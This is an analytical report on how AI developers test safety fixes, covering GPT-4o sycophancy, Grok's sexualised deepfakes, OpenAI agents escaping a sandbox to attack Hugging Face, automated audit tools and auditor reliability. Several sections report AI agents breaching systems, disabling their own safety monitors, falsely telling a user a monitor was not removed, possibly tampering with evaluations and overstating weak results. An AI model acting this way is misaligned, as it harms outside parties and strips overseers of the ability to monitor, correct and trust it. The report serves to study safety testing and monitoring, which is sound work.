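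OpenAI's most useful promise was to block a launch when testers have concerns, even if the metrics look good. The sycophancy test checks for a fault OpenAI already knows about, whereas testers may notice one that nobody has written a test for. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has kept this promise, because it would normally keep private any update it cancelled on testers' advice.

### xAI's restrictions on Grok's sexualised images

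Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In the weeks around New Year 2026, people used it to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images without their consent. Such images can spread as soon as someone posts them, so a later fix does little for the people in them.

xAI's first change was a limit on access. On 9 January, Grok announced that only paying subscribers could now generate or edit images, as Fortune (2026) reported. The idea was presumably that people who had given their card details would be easier to identify if they misused it. Experts, regulators and victims doubted that this would solve the problem. It also applied only on X. The separate Grok app still let people make images without subscribing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

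A broader change followed five days later. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes it as a response to a global backlash. X said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts on X and promised further limits in places where such content is illegal, but did not name those places.

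Neither X nor xAI appears to have published any tests of these measures, so the evidence comes from outsiders. Diciu reported for the radio station LBC that Guardian journalists could still use the separate app, which the first restriction had left out, to turn photographs of fully clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis. The journalists could also post the clips on X.

On 19 January, the European non-profit AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews (2026). Sexual use was still common, but this is only indirect evidence about the fix, because X had promised to stop the undressing of real people and some of the conversations may have involved imaginary people.

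Reuters tested the restrictions more directly. Nine of its reporters gave Grok a series of prompts and told it that the people in the pictures did not consent, as described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The chatbot still produced sexualised images, even after warnings that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated. However, Grok's public account on X was no longer producing them in the same numbers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the Reuters report. The restrictions had therefore worked on the public account, where the images were most visible, but failed in the chatbot. When Reuters asked about this, xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

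Nine reporters can't measure how often a filter fails, but a few successful attempts are enough to disprove a company's claim that its product will no longer do something. xAI could have run the same check before its announcement, with staff using photographs of themselves. They would have had to try every way of reaching Grok, including public posts, private chats and the separate app.

It is unclear whether this error ever ended. Months after xAI's pledge, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. When WIRED tried problematic prompts on other chatbots, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Google's Gemini refused one and complied with another. Other developers had evidently found ways to block these requests, so the technology was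 probably not the main obstacle to fixing Grok.

### Claims that new safeguards would have worked

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published some encouraging results for its safeguards. One came from "preliminary experiments" on ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software used in Codex, its coding product. The system prompt tells the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI found that this set-up could cut the model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts it uses when evaluating research models.

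This is promising, but OpenAI does not give the baseline rate or the number of runs, which readers would need to judge the result. If the baseline was 10%, the new rate would have to be below 0.1%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs. OpenAI also attributes the hundredfold reduction to the ChatGPT set-up in one part of the report and the Codex set-up in another, so it is unclear whether it tested one or both.

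A hundredfold reduction might still leave too many agents misbehaving. It would have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those seven might have achieved nothing without the others, or one of them might have found a way out and told the rest. The effect of a safeguard on a large group of agents is therefore hard to predict from its effect on each agent.

OpenAI also says that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents got online just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted private information from Hugging Face early on 11 July. The alarm could therefore have come up to two days after they got online, which would still have left time to stop them.

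Both claims rest on retrospective evidence, from cases people already knew about when they designed or adjusted the fix. To get prospective evidence, a company settles on a fix, decides what result would count as success, and then tests the fix on cases its designers have not seen.

The difference matters particularly for the monitor, because OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Suppose a monitor can recognise 60 of 100 kinds of misconduct. An incident involves ten kinds, and the monitor recognises four of them. Engineers then adjust it until it catches all ten. If they replay the incident, the monitor will score 100%. But it still recognises only 66 of the 100 kinds, and if the next incident involves ten other kinds, it will probably catch about six.

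Replaying an attack also doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. If OpenAI ran 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly paged the security team for one harmless run in 1,000, the team would receive 30 false alarms and might start to dismiss the real ones. A replay can show when the monitor would have raised an alarm, but not how the people on duty would have responded. Staff had already seen an alert on 27 June, traced it to the message board and let the evaluation continue.

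OpenAI has tried to address that problem with a new rule. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is sensible, and the company could test it with unannounced drills.

Retrospective tests are still worth running. They are quick and safe, and a monitor that missed the Hugging Face attack even with hindsight would clearly be inadequate. But when OpenAI replayed tasks on which its long-running model had misbehaved, it noted that the model would not necessarily attempt the same misconduct each time. A clean result could mean that the safeguard worked or that the model did not try anything.

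No outside review is known to have verified OpenAI's two claims about safeguards. METR and Redwood sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. METR says the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings", but does not say whether these included the claims about safeguards.

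### Evidence from new cases

Two incidents in October 2026 provide a little prospective evidence. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent switched off safety alerts on 3 October while working on a testing system, and that another agent removed a monitor three days later during a coding job. The second agent told its user that it had not removed the monitor.

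Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI's systems did not automatically stop either run, and that neither incident received the highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team. OpenAI already required an automatic reviewer for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. In August, the company had reported that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested from the Hugging Face incident. However, the reviewer apparently failed to block the new incidents.

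The two failures show why a good score on a past incident is weak evidence about the next one. They don't show that the reviewer is poor, because OpenAI has not said how many similar attempts the reviewer blocked, and these incidents were much less serious than an attack on another company. They also don't refute OpenAI's claim about its monitoring, which concerned a different kind of behaviour.

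OpenAI has since specifically instructed the reviewer to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. This is another quick fix designed around known cases, and the same question applies. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short.

A good prospective test of the reviewer would be fairly simple. OpenAI would stop changing the reviewer and write down a pass mark. People who had not worked on it would then invent new ways for an agent to weaken its monitoring, and stage them in a closed environment among many ordinary jobs. If the reviewer caught all of 30 varied attempts, OpenAI could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of attempts like those. The ordinary jobs would show how often it interrupts harmless work.

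The two-day containment trial described earlier deserves some of the same scepticism as OpenAI's claims. It looks certain to have caught the fault partly because it was designed with knowledge of how the fault appeared. Without that knowledge, a reasonable team in early July might have chosen fewer agents or easier tasks and missed the fault.

### Fixes that worked and never made the news

These three cases became known only because something went wrong, so they can't show how often untested fixes fail. Suppose companies release 1,000 untested fixes, 30 fail, and journalists report ten of the failures and one of the successes. Someone who relied on the news would conclude that ten out of eleven untested fixes fail, although the true rate is 3%.

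Some of the hurried fixes in these cases seem to have worked, though their success attracted little attention. OpenAI can't have tested its late-night change to GPT-4o's system prompt for long, but it says the new prompt removed much of the harm while engineers prepared the rollback. xAI's restrictions were flawed, but they reduced the large number of images coming from Grok's public account.

The bias can also run the other way, because some failures are never discovered. OpenAI's agents were online for more than eleven days before anyone there noticed, and a less destructive group might have gone undetected for much longer. GPT-4o's sycophancy was easier to spot because millions of people were talking to the model.

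Differences in openness also bias this list. Two of the three cases come from OpenAI, largely because it published detailed accounts of its own mistakes. A company that published nothing would look safer here even if it tested its fixes no better.

A company could estimate how often its lightly tested safety changes fail by listing every such change it releases and fully testing a random sample. If it tested 50 and found serious faults in five, the failure rate would probably be between 3% and 22%. That range is wide, but it would be better evidence than a collection of news stories. No major developer appears to have published such a figure.

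## Whether AI models can do the testing

AI models already help produce safety fixes. Anthropic had Claude look for fixes for ten alignment failures, cases where a model acts against its makers' intentions. Claude found fixes for all ten that did not make the model less capable, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. If companies start to produce fixes this way, verification debt will grow faster unless testing speeds up too. Anthropic checked the best methods partly with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another.

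### How one model audits another

Anthropic released Petri as free, open-source software in October 2025. Suppose a company has retrained a model to admit its mistakes and wants to know whether the training worked. An automated behavioural audit would go roughly like this.

1. A researcher writes a short instruction in plain English, called a seed, such as "find out whether the model hides an error from its user".
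2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It might invent an accounting firm, write the system prompt for the firm's bookkeeping assistant and make up a payment tool for the assistant to use.
3. The auditor plays the user and fakes the tool's replies, while the tested model responds as it would to a customer. The auditor adapts as it goes, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach.
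4. A judge model reads the whole transcript and scores it for deception, sycophancy and other faults.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic says this lets a researcher test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. People should also read some transcripts chosen at random, because reading only the ones the judge flagged will never reveal what it missed.

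Petri is meant for exploring, while its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. A model studies a description of the behaviour, then writes many scenarios designed to bring it out. The conversations and scoring work much as they do in Petri, and a second judge summarises the whole set. A team with a new fix could use Bloom to compare how often the fault occurs before and after the fix, and Petri to look for side effects.

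Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours, including sycophancy towards users with delusions. With a tool like this, OpenAI could easily have built the sycophancy test it lacked for its GPT-4o update.

Bloom is much less suitable for questions with an objectively right answer, such as whether a piece of code works, because the judge may not be able to tell if the answer is right. It also simulates the tools the tested model uses, so it can't show what would happen to real files or real people.

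### Scale and cost

Anthropic's first trial of Petri covered 14 models and 111 seeds, which the company called too few to explore many unusual cases. By January 2026 Petri had 181 seeds. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors ran every seed once and three judges scored each transcript, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each tested model. Gupta and colleagues generated 300 conversations for each of four behaviours on each of 16 models, 19,200 in all. Designing and generating these tests took only a few days.

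Petri has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used automated audits to assess thousands of transcripts, reviewed the training data, ran targeted tests for sabotage and cheating, and considered reports from people who had tried the model. It concluded that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as often overall as Opus 4.5, but was sometimes too quick to take risky actions without asking the user.

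Meridian Labs, a non-profit, is now responsible for Petri. Its manual for the tool, *Running Audits*, gives no price for an audit but explains what the cost depends on. The auditor usually uses the most tokens, because it processes the full conversation each time it chooses its next action. By default it can take up to 30 turns.

This rough estimate assumes that every model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, as in the earlier estimate of testing costs, and that each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. Over 30 turns, the auditor and the tested model each read about 930,000 tokens, because they reread the conversation at every turn. With three judges each reading the finished transcript once, an audit costs about $19, and 362 audits cost just under $7,000. Halving the number of turns would cut the cost by more than two-thirds.

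Human reading is a much tighter limit. A 60,000-token transcript is about 45,000 words and takes around three hours to read. One person would need about 27 working weeks to read all 362.

Cheaper models would reduce computing costs but could make the results unreliable. Meridian Labs says that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits, and that a weak judge can add enough noise to hide real differences between models.

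### How well the judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judges by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the transcripts in exactly the same order as the researchers. Opus 4.1 agreed with the researchers most reliably about the very good and very bad transcripts, which is useful because Bloom counts a score of 7 or more out of 10 as misbehaviour.

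This is encouraging, but 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.93. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped the two models do best.

A judge can also be too lenient and still have a high rank correlation with human scorers. If it scored every transcript two points lower than a person would, the order would be the same, so the correlation would be perfect. But every transcript that people scored 7 or 8 would fall below the threshold and not be counted. Gupta and colleagues looked at the few cases where Opus 4.1 and the human scorers strongly disagreed and found no systematic error of this kind. *Petri 2.0* uses judges from three developers but doesn't report how well they agree with one another or with people.

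The results also depend on the auditor. In one test, researchers instructed a model to become steadily peppier during a conversation. With most auditors, it scored about six points higher for this habit than the ordinary model, but with GPT-5 it scored only one point higher. A team using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely had the habit.

For this reason, Meridian Labs advises users to focus on differences between runs more than on absolute scores. This suits testing safety changes, since a team can run the same audit on the old and new versions of a model. Meridian Labs also tells users to discard or repeat any audit in which the auditor failed, for example by getting stuck in a loop.

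Automated audits also suffer from evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness by a median of 47.3%. However, they also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. A model that misses these opportunities will get a clean score even if it would have misbehaved had it noticed them.

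Another way to make an audit more realistic is to give the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real products. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to tell audits from real use. These materials raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8% without significantly changing how often the tested models cheated. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

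### OpenAI's plan for continuous red teaming

In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would use its models to attack its own defences. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company is investing in automation that will continuously test the boundaries around its research systems with simulated attacks. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

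According to the technical report on the attack, OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to test research environments regularly. The tools will look for weaknesses across software, supporting services and their configuration, instead of relying on tests of one system at a time. OpenAI's existing security and red teams are carrying out the first assessments, and the company is working towards red teaming that runs continuously and more autonomously. It is also adding automated probes to check that its controls work. It plans alignment audits to find unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour, and it will evaluate models that it uses only internally as well as those it releases.

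Containment is a good place to start automated testing, because an escape is easy to verify. If the attacking model reaches a decoy server outside the sandbox, containment has failed, and no judge model has to interpret the result. A system that automatically attacked the sandbox after every change could also have begun testing OpenAI's July fix on the day engineers installed it.

A failed attack is less informative than a successful one, since the attacker may not have been good enough or may not have tried. Having a model attack its own containment gives a realistic idea of what that model can do. But if it had a hidden motive to escape, it might find a hole and not report it. A different model would be less likely to share that motive, and testers could plant a few holes to see whether the attacker reports them.

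Continuous testing will also take computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

### What a proof about code can establish

Some checks can be both automatic and close to certain. A machine-checked proof begins with a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program always meets it, and a small, well-tested piece of software checks every step. Unlike a set of tests, the proof covers every case the specification describes. Its author doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker will reject a bad proof.

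Amazon has used such methods for a decade on its most critical security software, including its cryptography and the system that decides who may access what. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, Cook, the scientist who leads this work, tells Werner Vogels that Amazon can now apply its existing proof tools to changes that AI agents make in this code. One company-wide analysis tracks where data flows, to ensure that Amazon's systems encrypt all stored data and never log login credentials. AI can speed up both the writing and the checking of changes like these.

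Cook also says that people often struggle to agree on the rules, and that complex rules can contain contradictions nobody notices until someone tries to write the rules down exactly. Cook adds that finding a proof can take an impractical amount of computing, and that for some kinds of problem no method will always succeed.

A proof about software is little help in predicting how an AI model will behave. The program that runs a model mostly does arithmetic, and the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights set by training. Engineers could prove that the program does this arithmetic perfectly and still not know whether the model flatters people. They also lack an exact specification of flattery or deception, which a proof about either would need.

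AI models can prove useful things about the software around the model being tested, for example that every answer passes through a filter before it reaches the user. Such a proof would not show that the filter recognises instructions for making a weapon. A proof that a sandbox has no exits covers only the parts included in its specification. OpenAI's agents got out in July through a supporting service, which a proof about the sandbox alone might well have left out.

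Amazon also sells a product that translates written rules into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against them. Cook says it can verify accuracy "by up to 99%". At least some of the remaining errors presumably come from the translation, since ordinary language is much vaguer than logic.

### When a model repairs its own tests

Working "under time pressure", Anthropic's staff had Opus 4.6 repair the software that ran its own evaluations and analyse the results. Anthropic itself warned that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it. Such a model might, for example, rewrite a script to quietly drop the runs in which it had behaved worst.

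Anthropic thought this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it believes that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence came from evaluations that the model had helped to repair. But Anthropic also had reports from staff who used the model, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests. The first reason is plausible, but it rests on a general belief about Anthropic's training methods and will be less reassuring as models become more capable. Opus 4.6 was already better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors.

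A model without bad goals can still damage a test by accident. A mistake in a scoring script could make a dangerous model look safe, and a tired engineer may not spot it. Anthropic says it is monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it. One easy precaution would be to rerun the repaired tests on an older model with known faults, to see whether they still detect those faults.

### What happens when agents judge their own research

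Deciding what to test, and what the results mean, is a kind of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

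They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but their judgement was poor. They dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as real findings. An agent with the same habit on a safety team could report that a fix works when it had only run a few tests and seen no problem.

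The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found. Across dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and kept the same approach. R&D World reports that one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

This suggests that AI models can be fairly good critics, but that it is risky to let the model that did the work decide what to do with the criticism. A company could use AI reviewers and still require a person to approve any release that a reviewer had rejected.

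The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared. Testing a safety change is often easier than original research. Running a standard audit after each change is mostly engineering, which the agents did well, but working out how an unfamiliar fix might fail takes more of the judgement they lacked.

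### Why a second auditor may add little

Suppose a company has released 100 faulty changes, and an AI auditor catches 80 of them. The company adds a second auditor, which also catches 80% of faults. How much the second auditor helps depends on how many of the same faults both miss.

If their errors are independent, the second auditor catches 80% of the 20 faults that the first missed, and only four are left. If it has exactly the same blind spots, it finds nothing new and all 20 are left. In general, if each auditor catches a share *c* of the faults and *r* is the correlation between their results, then

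share missed by both = (1 − *c*)<sup>2</sup> + *r* × *c* × (1 − *c*)

| Second auditor | Correlation | Faults both auditors find | Faults left | Estimated total faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 64 | 4 | 100 |
| Many shared blind spots | 0.625 | 74 | 14 | 86 |
| Identical blind spots | 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The last column shows that identical auditors can also lead a company to underestimate the number of faults. A company can estimate the total by multiplying the two auditors' catches and dividing by the number that both found. With independent auditors, this gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is correct. With identical ones, it gives 80, so the company would conclude that it had found every fault while 20 remained in use.

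A weaker auditor that makes different mistakes can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes. An independent auditor that catches half of all faults would leave ten undetected, while the 80% auditor in the middle row would leave 14.

When one model writes a fix and another checks it, the simplest way to make their mistakes differ is to use models from different developers. If Claude writes a fix and another copy of Claude audits it, both may overlook the same problem. Models can also be biased towards their own work. Gupta and colleagues asked models to choose the best of several similar options, one of which was supposedly the model's own, and some Claude models tended to favour that one. Claude Sonnet 4 did this less when given more time to reason, mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge.

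Petri 2.0 already uses auditor models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may well share some blind spots, so a company would have to measure how independent the models are.

One way to test AI auditors is to plant faults on purpose and count how many each auditor catches. For ten unusual habits, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed a model to show the habit, then checked whether Bloom, an AI auditor, could tell it from the ordinary model. Bloom succeeded with nine but failed with the tenth, self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

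Ten planted faults are too few to measure an auditor's reliability well. An auditor that caught all ten might still miss a quarter of similar faults. To estimate an 80% catch rate to within ten percentage points, a company would need about 60 planted faults. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, especially if they come from a simple instruction. The people who plant them should keep changing them and hide them from whoever builds the auditor.

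Human spot checks can reveal faults that every AI auditor misses. Suppose two auditors miss the same faults and raise no false alarms. They clear 920 changes, including 20 faulty ones. If people thoroughly test a random tenth of these, they will probably find about two faults, and have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Most of the faults would remain in use, but the company would learn that around 20 had got through and that its estimate of 80 faults in total was wrong.

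People's time also limits how many auditors a company can use, because someone has to look into every false alarm. If each auditor wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound changes, one auditor produces 45 false alarms and two independent auditors produce about 88 between them.
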